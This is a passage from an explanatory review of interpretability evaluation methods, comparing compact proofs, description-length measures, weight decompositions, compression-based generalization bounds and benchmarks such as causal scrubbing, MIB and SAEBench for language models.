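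One of ARC's replies is that anyone can submit a counterargument, so the estimate should become reliable once people or programs have searched thoroughly for structure. But we would still need to know when the search has been thorough enough. Surprise accounting may also help, if it counts the bits needed to specify which arguments were chosen. Specifying which 50 of 100 considerations to include takes about 96 bits, so a selective explanation would have to remove a lot of surprise to justify its length.

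A third reply is that a good method has to work on average over many questions or many versions of a network, so a lucky or rigged answer to one question isn't enough. For AlgZoo, ARC suggests adding noise to the weights and comparing the estimate with the measured accuracy each time. This tests average performance well, but for rare events it works only where sampling can supply the true answer. With GPT-2 small and texts of 1,024 tokens, the 17 billion runs that Wu and colleagues used would take one chip well over a year. For events too rare to sample, we would have to trust that a method that is accurate for one-in-a-million events is also accurate for one-in-a-trillion events.

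ARC's main answer to deliberate deception is to build the explanation during training. In ARC's version of the principle for trained networks, a second program monitors training and records the structure as it forms. The estimator uses this record without checking it, because the guarantee concerns the average accuracy of the whole procedure. Checking the record would multiply the estimator's computation by the number of parameters. This makes sense for a company that trains its own model and controls both programs, but it gives little reassurance to an outsider who receives only the finished weights and an explanation from someone with an interest in the result.

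These replies remain plans until ARC or someone else has a method that works on trained networks of a realistic size. The objection therefore means that a heuristic estimate can't yet replace proof as a score that interpreters try to maximise. The estimates may still be useful, since engineers rely on unproved estimates all the time.

### Proving one part and estimating the rest

In his conversation with Filan, Gross suggested combining the two approaches by using proof for the structured parts of a network and sampling or a default assumption for the parts that seem random. He stressed that this was his own view of heuristic arguments, not ARC's.

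In the attention table of the Max-of-K networks, for example, a prover could treat the main component exactly. Filan proposed handling the noise left over in the product of the four matrices by computing a random sample of the product's entries and checking that they are small.

Suppose someone did this with GPT-2's vocabulary, sampling whole rows instead of single entries. Each of the 50,257 rows corresponds to one possible last token. If 3,000 random rows all stay within the limit, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of the rows, or about 50 tokens, exceed it. The prover could then count every input that ends in one of those tokens as an error. If all tokens are equally likely, this lowers the accuracy bound by 0.1 percentage points. The check takes about 6% of the computation needed to multiply out the whole table.

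Gross liked the idea and was looking for someone to work on it with him. He had started with proofs because mathematicians already know what counts as a proof and how to combine them. Combining probabilistic claims is harder. The same matrix often appears in several paths through a network, so errors in different paths may be correlated, and one has to decide whether the paths can share samples. He hadn't worked out what bounds the method would give. Non-linear layers would also be a problem, as they are for a full proof, because there is no single table whose rows one could sample.

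A hybrid of this kind gives up certainty only where the prover has found no structure, and it identifies those parts explicitly. It would also correct a flaw in proof length as a measure, because an explanation would no longer lose most of its score to noise that has no effect. But graders would have to decide which parts of a network an interpreter may declare to be noise, and an interpreter who wants a high score has a strong incentive to include the difficult parts.

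## Description length applied to language models

Researchers can already count bits for language models, because doing so doesn't require working out what a network might do on untested inputs. They have counted the bits needed to send a model's activations, split a model's weights into parts that take few bits to describe, and compressed whole models to guarantee a limit on their loss on new text. These guarantees extend to the largest models and require no interpretability.

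### Sending activations with a sparse autoencoder

Suppose a sparse autoencoder has a dictionary of 32,768 features, and 50 of them are active on a token. Since 32,768 is 2¹⁵, identifying each feature takes 15 bits. With another 8 bits for each feature's strength, sending the active features takes 50 × 23 = 1,150 bits. Sending GPT-2 small's 768 activations directly, at 8 bits each, takes 6,144 bits. These are round numbers, but they are close to those of the published autoencoder in the earlier comparison.

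The receiver also needs the dictionary, which contains 32,768 × 768, or about 25 million, numbers. At 16 bits each, that is 403 million bits. The code saves 4,994 bits per token, so the total savings equal the size of the dictionary after about 80,000 tokens, or 40,000 if 8 bits per number are enough. Both figures are small next to the billions of tokens in a training set.

The reconstruction error matters far more. If the autoencoder accounts for 93% of the variance, as the published one does, the errors have 7% of the variance of the activations. They are therefore about a quarter as large, and sending each error to the original precision takes about 1.9 bits less than sending the activation itself. The 768 errors take about 4,670 bits in total. With the 1,150 bits for the features, the message is 5,820 bits long, only 5% shorter than the direct one, so the savings take about 1.2 million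 tokens to equal the length of the dictionary.

Ayonrinde and colleagues avoid this by accepting any reconstruction within a set tolerance. But then the direct code should have the same tolerance. According to a standard result in information theory, 1.9 bits per number, or about 1,470 bits in total, are enough in principle to send the activations with a 7% error. At equal error, the autoencoder's message is about a fifth shorter, not five times shorter.

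Ayonrinde and colleagues also allow the tolerance to be a limit on how much the model's loss rises when the reconstruction replaces the real activations. The description can then omit the missing 7% if it doesn't affect the model's predictions. In practice, the missing part does seem to affect them. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* cites an earlier test in which researchers replaced one layer of GPT-4 with the output of an autoencoder with 16 million features. The altered model did only as well as a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute.

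### Choosing a dictionary by its bit count

Researchers usually try to make as few features active as possible for a given error. Taken to the extreme, this gives every possible text its own feature, so that only one is active at a time. For texts of 128 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary, naming that feature takes 1,999 bits, and its strength takes another 7. The total of 2,006 is more than the 1,405 bits of the published autoencoder, even before anyone pays for a dictionary with about 10⁶⁰² rows. (The paper prints 13,993 bits, which is what one gets by multiplying the two terms instead of adding them. The conclusion is the same, but the margin is much smaller.)

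A milder form of the problem is feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary divides one feature into several narrower ones. Suppose features A and B each occur on 10% of tokens. The dictionary can contain just A and B, or separate entries for "A only", "B only" and "both". The table shows the results of Ayonrinde and colleagues' formulas for two cases, with the shortest average code used to record whether each feature is active.

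| A and B occur together on | Dictionary | Active features per token | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of tokens | A, B | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| 1% of tokens | A only, B only, both | 0.19 | 0.95 |
| 8% of tokens | A, B | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| 8% of tokens | A only, B only, both | 0.12 | 0.69 |

Splitting always lowers the count of active features, but it lowers the bit count only when A and B occur together often enough to justify a separate entry for the pair.

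To test this, Ayonrinde and colleagues trained autoencoders only on images of handwritten digits. They trained a range of dictionaries to the same reconstruction error, rounded the feature strengths to about 5 bits and counted the bits. The features looked like whole digits in very sparse dictionaries and small dots in the densest ones. The shortest description came from a dictionary in between, whose features looked like pen strokes.

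More recently, *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) used description length to compare ordinary sparse autoencoders with ones that switch on features in blocks. This comparison was also on images, using the vision model DINOv3. Blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest description. Both results suggest that counting bits is a sensible way to set the size of a dictionary. For language models, the evidence is a calculation from published figures, and it doesn't show that the dictionary with the shortest code contains the features people find most meaningful.

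### Splitting the weights into parts

Features describe the results of a network's computation. To describe what produces them, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, split up the weights instead. They treat all the weights of a network as one long list θ and look for components P₁, P₂ and so on, each a list of the same length, such that

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

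Many sets of lists add up to θ, so they impose two further conditions. A few components should be enough to reproduce the network's output on any given input. Each component should also be simple, meaning that its matrices have low rank and it involves few layers. For example, the weights that store the fact that the sky is blue may be spread across many neurons and layers, but they should form a single component, and removing it should not change the network's output on a text about something else. When an input needs fewer and simpler components, the part of the network used on it takes fewer bits to describe.

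Training alternates between two steps. The first uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output for a given input. The second runs the network with only the most important components and adjusts them until the output matches the original network's. Braun and colleagues tried this on three toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew. One stored more features than it had internal units, one computed more functions than it had neurons, and one spread its functions over several layers. The method found the right components in all three, up to a small error.

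This is impractical for a language model, because every component is as large as the network. A hundred components of GPT-2 small would contain 12.4 billion numbers. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), by three of the same researchers, uses rank-one matrices as parts, each the product of one column and one row. Each part of a 768 by 3,072 MLP matrix takes 3,840 numbers instead of 2.4 million. A separate network predicts how important each part is for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. During training, the method shrinks the unimportant parts by random amounts and penalizes any change in the output. On the toy network with more features than units, the parts were nearly the right size, whereas the earlier method made them about 10% too small.

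### A language model in 10,000 parts

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, from the interpretability company Goodfire and its collaborators, applies a third version of the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The main change guards against using a separate component for every text in the dataset, with weights chosen to give the right output for that text alone. Such components would reproduce the network's output for every text perfectly, but they would amount to a lookup table and explain nothing about how the network works.

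Such components would interfere with one another if several were present at once. The new method therefore searches for the combination of supposedly unimportant parts that changes the output most, and trains the parts to reduce that change. This resembles the pessimal ablation in compact proofs, except that a search can miss the worst case.

The researchers split 24 matrices, including all the large ones except the token tables at the input and output. They allowed 38,912 parts, but only about 10,000 ended up in use, and on average 205 were active on each token. The table shows the model's loss with different sets of parts. The last column compares each loss with the model's own training, so 12% means the parts did as well as the original model did 12% of the way through its training.

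| Parts used | Loss | Training recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important parts, with the others shrunk at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Naming 205 of 10,000 parts takes about 2,700 bits, and those parts contain 1% to 3% as many numbers as the original matrices. That is a large reduction for a single token, but the full collection of parts is about as large as the matrices, so the method doesn't shrink the file.

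The bit count also leaves out the network that decides which parts are important. Based on its published dimensions, this network has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to describe. It reads activations from every layer and from both earlier and later tokens. A sender who has already run the model can use the network to list the 205 parts, and the receiver then doesn't need it. But someone who wants to predict from the parts alone what the model will do with a new text needs the network to make the list.

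The parts are also not fully robust. The researchers measured how far the search could push the model's predictions from the original ones, on a scale where 0 means identical. The distance was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40 after 320, at which point the altered model gives almost no probability to tokens that are likely under the original. The researchers suspect that much better robustness is possible, but they don't want it to be complete, because a network may contain many inactive circuits that each add a little noise. An unrestricted search can remove the circuits whose noise is negative, and the noise from the rest then adds up to a large error.

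Structureless noise causes the same problem for compact proofs, where a prover has to allow for it. When the Goodfire researchers evaluate the parts, they make the search use the same choices for every text in a batch, so that it can't exploit the noise in any single text. They admit they don't know how much robustness is enough.

### Larger language models

In a post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers call their approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) later tested it on larger models in *Weights Read and Write Features*, with less encouraging results. They compared it with their own new method on one weight matrix from each of three models. They gave a language model four texts on which a part is active and one from a different part, and asked it to pick the odd one out, a task on which guessing scores 0.20.

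| Model | Goodfire's method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-2B (Google) | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Qwen-3-8B (Alibaba) | 0.22 | 0.57 |

Some caution is warranted because Cao and colleagues were running a competitor's method, and its developers warn that several settings need extensive tuning for each new model.

The new method ties every part to a feature of a sparse autoencoder, so that the part is active exactly when the feature is. It trains the parts to reproduce the output of their own matrix instead of the model's final output. Cao and colleagues left out the requirements that the parts add up to the weights and withstand removal, because these had mixed or harmful effects in their tests.

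With this method they split all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 parts. GPT-2 small seems to be the largest language model that anyone has decomposed across all its layers. They recovered several known steps in how the model picks the right name in sentences about Mary and John. When they deleted one pair of parts from the weights, the attention pattern they had attributed to that pair largely disappeared. But the description is long, because the parts contain about a billion numbers, twelve times as many as the matrices. And since the parts no longer have to add up to the weights, a short list of active parts may summarise a matrix's output well without describing the matrix.

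### Compressing a model to guarantee its loss

Description length has also produced guarantees for models with billions of parameters. The argument starts from Hoeffding's inequality, by which the chance that a model chosen in advance has an average loss on m random documents at least ε below its true average is at most exp(−2mε²/Δ²), where Δ is the range of possible losses. This bound doesn't cover a model chosen by training on those documents, because among enough candidates, some will do well on them by luck.

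To allow for this, we fix a code for models before seeing the data, such that no codeword is the beginning of another. A model whose codeword has L bits gets a failure probability of δ/2ᴸ. There are so few short codewords that all these probabilities add up to at most δ. If we set exp(−2mε²/Δ²) equal to δ/2ᴸ and solve for ε, we find that with probability at least 1 − δ,

loss on new documents ≤ loss on training documents + Δ · √((L · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

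The bound covers every model in the code at once, including the one that training happened to find.

For language models, L is usually far too large for the bound to be useful. With 124 million parameters at 16 bits each and 10 million documents, the square root is about 8.3, and the bound is vacuous because the gap can't exceed Δ. To bring the square root down to 0.3, we would have to compress the model about 760-fold, to about a fiftieth of a bit per parameter.

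*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023), by Lotfi and colleagues, gave the first useful generalization bounds for large language models, the largest with more than 800 million parameters. They restricted training so that the change from the random starting weights would be easy to compress. But their next paper, *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), reports that the models with these bounds wrote ungrammatical text.

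That paper counts tokens instead of documents, which makes m hundreds or thousands of times larger, and gets non-vacuous bounds for models with up to 70 billion parameters. Tokens in a text aren't independent, so the paper also uses a different theorem, which bounds how well the model would predict the next token if someone drew it again after each context in the training data. This is a narrower kind of new text than a document the model has never seen.

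Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened the token version. Up to small terms, their limit on the gap between this expected loss and the training loss is

C · ln V + Σ · √C + √(2C) + q, with C = (N/D) · b · ln 2

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, b the number of bits kept per parameter and V the vocabulary size. Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token, and q is the loss added by rounding the weights.

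Finzi and colleagues give typical values for a model with one parameter for every 20 training tokens and each parameter rounded to 3 bits. The four terms are then about 1.2, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.1 nats, which add up to 1.8 (a nat is 1.44 bits). If the training loss is 2 nats, the guarantee is 3.8. A loss of 2 is as good as choosing among 7 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 3.8 among 45, from a vocabulary of 50,000. Finzi and colleagues tested the theory on the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They expect the guarantee to improve with size, because rounding harms larger models less and their loss varies less.

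These results are impressive, since the crosscoder proof has not produced a non-vacuous bound on a whole language model, but getting them required no understanding of the models. The training loss in the formula is computed by brute force, by running the model on its training text. The theorem adds only that the loss on redrawn tokens is unlikely to be much higher.

These bounds also measure compression of the training text rather than of the network. A model with 12 billion parameters at 3 bits each takes 36 billion bits to send. At a loss of 2 nats per token, correcting its predictions for its 240 billion training tokens takes about 690 billion more. Sending the text without a model would take about 3,700 billion bits, so the model shortens the message fivefold. In this two-part code, the network is the explanation of the text, so the compression doesn't explain how the network itself works.

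### How the count changes with the code

The bit count depends on conventions unrelated to anyone's understanding. The table shows the opening example under different codes, with the same 50 active features each time.

| Code | Sparse message | Direct message | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits per value | 1,150 | 6,144 | 5.3 |
| 4 bits per value | 950 | 3,072 | 3.2 |
| 16 bits per value | 1,550 | 12,288 | 7.9 |
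| 8 bits per value, no bits spent on the order of the features | 936 | 6,144 | 6.6 |

Ayonrinde and colleagues choose the precision in a reasonable way, lowering it until the error exceeds a tolerance. The tolerance therefore determines the number of bits, which makes it fair to compare two autoencoders with the same code and the same tolerance. But the tolerance is still a choice, and a different one may favour a different dictionary.

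*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* derives how the right precision for weights differs from part to part. Each extra bit halves the rounding error in a part, but the error does damage every time the part is active. If the damage grows with the square of the error, a part that is active 1,024 times as often needs 5 more bits per number to keep the total damage the same. The researchers use this argument to justify a training penalty that discourages parts from being active too often, though they write that they found it largely by trial and error.

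Their method for grouping parts into larger components shows how much can depend on the code. It minimises the sum, over all groups, of

s · (log₂ k + α · r)

where s is how often a group is active, k is the number of groups and r is the number of parts in the group. The first term in the bracket is the cost of naming a group to someone who already has the full list. The second is the cost of sending the group's contents to someone who doesn't, and α sets how much that matters. Suppose two parts are equally common and there are 10,000 groups. With α = 1, the method favours merging them if one is active more than 13% of the time that the other is. With α = 10, the threshold is 60%. The network is the same, but the components it supposedly consists of are not. The researchers say they didn't tune α carefully, and they mostly interpreted the parts without grouping them.

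### Short messages that nobody can read

For a long enough text, sending GPT-2's weights and the text takes far fewer bits than encoding the activations with any autoencoder, because the receiver can run the model to recompute them. At 8 bits per parameter, the weights take about a billion bits, but they are sent only once, and each token then takes 16 bits instead of 1,150. If we count the bits needed to send the autoencoder's dictionary, running the model gives the shorter message for any text of more than about 520,000 tokens, so by description length alone, the network is the best explanation of its own activations.

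Ayonrinde and colleagues can rule this out because they require more than shortness. An explanation must also have what they call independent additivity, which means that a reader can understand each feature separately and then add up the results. An autoencoder's decoder meets this condition, since it adds one vector per active feature, but a network with non-linear layers doesn't. The reply succeeds, but it gives the bit count a smaller role, because additivity makes an explanation readable and the bit count only ranks the explanations that are additive.

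Even a message in an additive code, such as "feature 20,417, strength 3.2", can't be understood until someone works out what feature 20,417 stands for. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* used Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, to read up to 30 examples for each of the 10,000 most active parts and write a label of about eight words. The bit count doesn't include these labels, so it would be the same even if they were all wrong.

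A better check on a label is whether it lets someone predict the effect of changing the part. The researchers edited by hand a part that is active in the middle of emoticons, and succeeded in making the model continue with the letter "o". Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects, and the researchers acknowledge that they picked a favourable case. Still, the edit is direct evidence that the label correctly describes what this part does, and counting bits cannot provide such evidence.

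### How the parts compute one another

Lists of the active features at one layer and the next don't explain how the first set produces the second. A short code can also produce the right output through a different computation from the network's. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* shows this with transcoders, sparse networks that stand in for a model's MLP layers. Transcoders trained and tested on the original model's activations raised the loss by only about 0.2 at best. When each one instead received activations that earlier transcoders had altered, the loss rose by about 3. Transcoders trained on altered activations failed when given the original ones. Each set had learned to compensate for a particular pattern of errors instead of copying what the MLPs do. The weight parts raised the loss by 0.3 to 0.4 in both settings, which supports the claim that they belong to the network's own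 computation.

The researchers trace which parts of the weights influence which others on a given text, but they point out that nobody could calculate the model's output from the resulting diagram. They also write that a short description of the weights in use is only a stand-in for a short description of the computation.

The gap is hard to close by counting bits more carefully. A receiver who has the parts can work out everything they do together by running the network, so an account of their interactions adds no new information. Such an account therefore doesn't improve the description length, but it does improve the proof length, because proof length includes the computation that the receiver would have to do.

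The researchers reply that good parts should make the interactions simpler. If many parts interacted strongly at the same neurons, it would be hard to remove the unimportant ones in any combination without changing the output. Their first measurements suggest that the interactions are simpler than the worst case, but they call this evidence far from definitive. They still lack a general measure of how simple a part's computation is, and list finding one as an open problem.

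## Whether the measures can serve as benchmarks

A benchmark lets researchers who disagree about a method run the same test and compare scores. To be practical for interpretability, it has to run on real language models at a tolerable cost, and preparing an entry shouldn't take months of expert work. It also has to rank accurate explanations above plausible but false ones. Its scores should mean the same thing on different models, and they should be hard to raise without a better understanding of the network, because automated interpreters will optimise for them.

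Gross and colleagues sum up their proposal on a conference slide as "Proof length can be a metric on mech interp". The table shows how well proof length and description length meet each requirement.

| Requirement | Proof length | Description length |
|---|---|---|
| Runs on real language models | Not yet, because the bounds are vacuous | Yes |
| Ranks explanations sensibly | Yes on small networks, among proofs of similar length | Only among explanations of the same form, with the same code and error |
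| Compares across models | Poorly, unless one compares growth rates | Poorly, because the code and the tolerance are choices |
| Resists gaming | Well, for the property in the theorem | Partly, since a short message can be unreadable |
| Needs little expert labour | No, apart from the crosscoder procedure | Yes, once someone has fixed the code |

Vacuous bounds are a bigger problem for a benchmark than for a research programme, because a benchmark can't rank methods if they all get a bound of zero on a language model. Description length avoids this because one can always count the bits. But it works best for comparing explanations of the same kind, such as two sparse autoencoders for the same layer. Researchers haven't agreed on a code that would also cover a circuit or a written account of what an attention head does.

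Savings over brute force aren't comparable between tasks either. The cubic proof for Max-of-K rests on the same insight whether the input has four tokens or twenty, but it is 2²² times shorter than brute force with four tokens and about 2¹¹⁹ times shorter with twenty. The extra savings come from the larger input space, not from further understanding.

### What researchers use now

Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced causal scrubbing in 2022. A researcher states which parts of a network matter for a behaviour and what information each part carries, then replaces everything the explanation treats as irrelevant with activations from other, randomly chosen inputs. The network should still perform well if the explanation is right, so the score is the share of its performance that remains. Chan and colleagues tried the method on a small network that checks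 whether brackets balance and on a two-layer language model. Filan credits it with showing researchers that their explanations held up less well than they had thought. Because the method tests a random sample, it can miss rare exceptions.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), by Mueller and colleagues (2025), compares methods for finding explanations. In its circuit track, a method ranks a model's connections by how much they matter for a task, such as arithmetic or the sentences about Mary and John. The tester keeps the top-ranked connections, replaces the rest with values from a different prompt, and repeats this for circuits of many sizes. In the other track, a method has to find where the model stores a particular quantity, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. The tester changes the activations there and checks whether the output changes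 as predicted.

MIB's language models range from GPT-2 small to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta. On the second track, features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the model's raw activations. The benchmark covers only tasks for which someone can specify the right answer and the relevant quantities in advance. Miller and colleagues found in 2024 that measures of a circuit's faithfulness are very sensitive to how the experimenter ablates the rest of the network.

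SAEBench, by Karvonen and colleagues (2025), scores sparse autoencoders on eight measures. Some describe the autoencoder itself, such as its reconstruction error, and others test whether its features are useful for tasks such as removing information about gender from a model's activations. Karvonen and colleagues compared more than 200 autoencoders, trained on Google's Gemma-2-2B and on a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. Better scores on the usual measures of reconstruction and sparsity did not reliably lead to better results on the practical tasks. The same could be true of any benchmark that relies on a convenient substitute for understanding, including a bit count.

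Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, list MIB and SAEBench among several tests of whether the parts a method identifies cause a behaviour. They recommend also checking how much of the behaviour an explanation covers, whether it stays the same when one changes the random seed or paraphrases the input, and whether it helps people. They acknowledge that all these checks together may take too many resources for large studies. The ranking of methods may also depend on the task, since a method that works well for factual recall may do poorly on reasoning.

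Nobody knows the correct explanation of an ordinary language model, which is a problem for all these tests. Some researchers therefore build networks with known circuits. Tracr, a tool from Google DeepMind, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) used it to make 121 test networks, and Gupta and colleagues (2024) trained more natural-looking networks to follow a chosen program. Researchers can then score a method by how well it recovers the parts of the network that carry out the program. But these networks are small and unusually tidy, so a method can succeed on them and still fail on an ordinary language model.

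The proofs about group operations did something these tests can't. They separated two published explanations of networks in which nobody had planted an answer.

### Two ways to score well without explaining anything

Gross told Filan that he developed the proof measure with some extreme cases in mind because he wanted a metric that nobody could game. In one such case, an interpreter submits the whole network as the explanation. Causal scrubbing gives this explanation a perfect score because the tester has nothing to overwrite.

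One could penalize an explanation for each part it uses. Gross objected that this ties every explanation to the network's own division into parts, when a different division might be clearer. But if interpreters may regroup the parts freely, someone can submit a single part that runs the whole network. Filan suggested penalizing the length of each part's description instead, measured by compressing the description like a file and counting the bits. But in Gross's other case, the network that always finds the largest number, the shortest description is "it computes the maximum", which doesn't explain how the network does this.

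Newer benchmarks handle the first case fairly well. In MIB's circuit track, a method can't score well just by keeping the whole network, because the test also covers much smaller circuits. Barez and colleagues propose a measure called specificity:

|s(S, B)| / Σ |s(S, B′)|

Here s(S, B) is the effect on behaviour B of intervening on the parts S, and the sum runs over the behaviour of interest and a set of control behaviours. With nine controls, the whole-network explanation gets a specificity of about 0.1, because ablating the entire network ruins all ten behaviours about equally.

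Descriptions that leave out the mechanism are harder to exclude. A circuit is a list of connections, so a method can do well on MIB's circuit track without explaining what the connections compute. Barez and colleagues suggest measuring how much more often people predict a model's behaviour correctly when they have the explanation. But anyone who knows the rule "output the largest number" can predict the four-number networks' outputs 99.9% of the time, so the rule would get an excellent score even though it doesn't describe attention or copying.

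Despite these objections, Gross thinks highly of causal scrubbing. He told Filan that a probabilistic version of compact proofs would look a lot like it. The interpreter would state a structured version of the network's computation, and the tester would use random swaps to check that the network matches it. The score would add the computation needed for this check to the computation needed to run the explanation. An interpreter who submitted the whole network as the explanation would then save no computation compared with running the network.

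Such a hybrid could produce scores on language models now, because a loose worst-case bound would no longer reduce every entry's score to zero. But the benchmark would also have to require claims about a network's internal parts, as causal scrubbing does. Otherwise it would reward testing the network on random inputs, which takes little computation and no insight. About 69,000 random inputs are enough to confirm with high confidence that a network almost always outputs the maximum.

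### Scoring by the frontier or by the exponent

An explanation can lead to several proofs, some short with loose bounds and others long with tight bounds. On a plot of the bound against the computation needed to check it, the best proofs form a curve called the Pareto frontier. Filan asked whether one could reduce this curve to a single number by measuring how much of the area above the brute-force line lies under the curve.

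Gross had not calculated this. He pointed out that the published plots use a logarithmic scale for computation, which distorts areas. The table applies Filan's idea to the average results for the four-number task, using the best available proof at each amount of computation.

| Scale for computation | Share of the area from the cubic proof | Share added by the sub-cubic proof |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91% | 0.00003% |
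| Logarithmic, starting at one operation | 43% | 6% |
| Logarithmic, starting at 2²⁰ operations | 76% | 11% |

On a linear scale, the cubic proof gets nearly all the credit, though it needs little more than the insight that the network attends to a single token. Everything the researchers learned in order to shorten the proof further adds almost nothing to the score. A logarithmic scale divides the credit more sensibly, but it can't start at zero, and the score depends heavily on where the scale starts.

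Gross also argued that some of the area is unreachable by any proof. For example, he thought a prover with roughly the computation of one forward pass could do no better than check a single input. He would prefer to compare an explanation with the best frontier that a search over all possible proofs could find. This would be fairer, but nobody knows where that frontier lies, even for the four-number task. Fine-tuning the network or allowing probabilistic proofs would also move it.

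Later in the conversation, Gross proposed a different scale, based on the exponents in the formula for a proof's length. For the four-number task, the exponent of the vocabulary size falls from 4 for brute force to 3 for the cubic proof and 2 for the sub-cubic proof. Each drop reflects something the researchers understood about the network. For a language model, the target would be Gross's ideal length, which grows as the sum of the number of parameters and the number of data points, rather than their product.

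Exponents make it easier to compare networks of different sizes. The cubic proof has an exponent of 3 for any input length, whereas its saving over brute force changes enormously with input length. But an exponent doesn't measure how tight the bound is, and proofs of almost the same length can differ greatly in tightness. Gross therefore wanted a second axis for faithfulness and suggested causal scrubbing to measure it. Finding an exponent also takes manual work, because a program can count the operations in one proof, but someone has to work out how that count would grow with the size of the network.

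### How current interpretability scores

Gross told Filan that the interpretability research everyone is doing is "horrible" by the strict standard of compact proofs. He thought existing explanations might do slightly better than brute force at one end of the trade-off between proof length and tightness of the bound, and give a slightly non-vacuous bound at the other. He expected most explanations that do more than merge nearly identical texts to make the bound vacuous. This was his impression, since he had not looked closely at how the measure applies to frontier models.

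He doesn't judge the whole field by this, because most interpretability research has a different aim from a full proof. Current methods are nowhere near providing certainty that a network will never do a particular thing, but he thinks researchers are doing decently well at discovering meaningful structure in networks. He hopes that interpretability will eventually show how capabilities such as programming, mathematics and deception work and what simpler pieces they consist of. Such a discovery can be valuable even if the unexplained remainder of the network makes every bound vacuous.

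Research on modular addition supports him. Judged by proof length, the early trigonometric account gave no understanding of the MLP, yet it was largely right, and Yip and colleagues built on it. A benchmark based only on finished proofs would be a poor guide to which unfinished explanations deserve more work.

### Whether the score grades the explanation or the mathematics

Gross told Filan that essentially all of a proof deals with error terms rather than the core story. In the proofs about group operations, for example, nearly all the computation goes into showing that the real network is close enough to the idealised one.

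The most serious objection to proof length as a benchmark is that it would measure skill at bounding errors, which may have little to do with insight into the network. If two people submit the same explanation, the one who knows a better inequality gets a better score.

Gross replies that difficulties in a proof come from difficulties in understanding the network. Whenever he got stuck trying to shorten a proof and thought hard about why, he found something about the network he didn't understand. According to the slides from Topos Institute, for example, the error limit for the MLP in modular addition is loose because the researchers don't understand how the network aligns and scales its rectangles. Gross told Filan that they don't know why the errors cancel so well.

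Some of the evidence supports this reply, since better understanding of the network led to better bounds in two cases. In the group networks, many of the failed proofs pointed to real departures from the explanation. In Max-of-K, the researchers found better inequalities partly because they knew which tables barely vary.

The reply is less convincing for noise. The cancellation in a modular addition network might be an accident of its weights, and we might learn nothing about how networks add by explaining it. Gross himself set aside the growth of errors between layers in the crosscoder project as uninteresting, because he thought it mostly reflects the difference between the worst case and a random case. If we describe every loose bound as a gap in understanding, no result could count against the reply. The reply is informative only where someone later finds the missing fact and the bound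 improves.

A benchmark could reduce the problem by giving every entrant the same tools for bounding errors. Gross compares this part of a proof to the statistical test at the end of an experiment, which is fiddly but works much the same way for any hypothesis. If he is right, the organisers could write the tools once for each architecture, and differences in score would mostly reflect the explanations. The tools might still suit some explanations better than others. Wu and colleagues worried about this in their own translation of the coset account into a proof.

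### What a good score leaves out

*Evaluating Explanations* compares compact proofs with clustering, sparse autoencoders and circuits, using criteria from the philosophy of science. It finds compact proofs promising because they take many of these criteria into account, above all accuracy and simplicity. It rates them poorly on unification, which is the ability of one explanation to connect many observations. For observations x₁ to xₙ and an explanation E, the paper measures this connection as

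log [P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) · … · P(xₙ | E))]

Suppose an explanation gives each of two behaviours a probability of 1/4. If it treats them as unrelated, the probability of seeing both is 1/16 and the score is zero. If it traces both to one mechanism, so that they always occur together, that probability is 1/4 and the score is log₂ 4, or two bits.

The paper's example from language models is the induction head, which seems to be involved in many tasks. An account that uses one such mechanism to explain ten tasks is better than ten separate accounts, but a proof about a single task gets no credit for this reuse. A benchmark could reward reuse by requiring proofs of several theorems about the same model and counting shared steps only once.

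Another criterion is fruitfulness, or how well an explanation predicts observations that were not available when it was proposed. Researchers often test this by using the explanation for a practical task, such as making a model forget something. A compact proof covers one set of weights and a stated set of inputs, so it can score perfectly without showing that the explanation applies to another model, or even to the same model after more training. The paper also calls for explanations that appeal to general laws about neural networks. It compares cataloguing a model's features to naming every beetle species in an ecosystem without learning how the species evolved or interact.

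Even simplicity has several meanings. It can refer to the number of entities an explanation mentions, the number of bits needed to state it, or the length of the shortest program that generates it, and these may rank explanations differently. Proof length adds another measure, the computation needed for checking. *Evaluating Explanations* treats the right choice for interpretability as an open question, so choosing one measure for a benchmark means taking a position on that question.

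Neither proof length nor description length tests whether a person learns anything from the explanation. Filan imagined training a model to do well on a compact-proof benchmark for GPT-4, then reading the resulting proof and feeling unenlightened. Gross replied that a sufficiently compact proof would at least establish that a short explanation exists, leaving the problem of translating between mathematics and the way people think. He was optimistic about solving it, though he thought the proof might have to be very compact, with the part about the idealised model kept separate from the part that matches it to the real one. Researchers could test directly whether people can use the explanation, but Barez and colleagues note that such studies are expensive. The results also depend on who takes part, since an explanation that is clear to an interpretability researcher may be unclear to an expert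 in another field.

### Proofs written by AI systems

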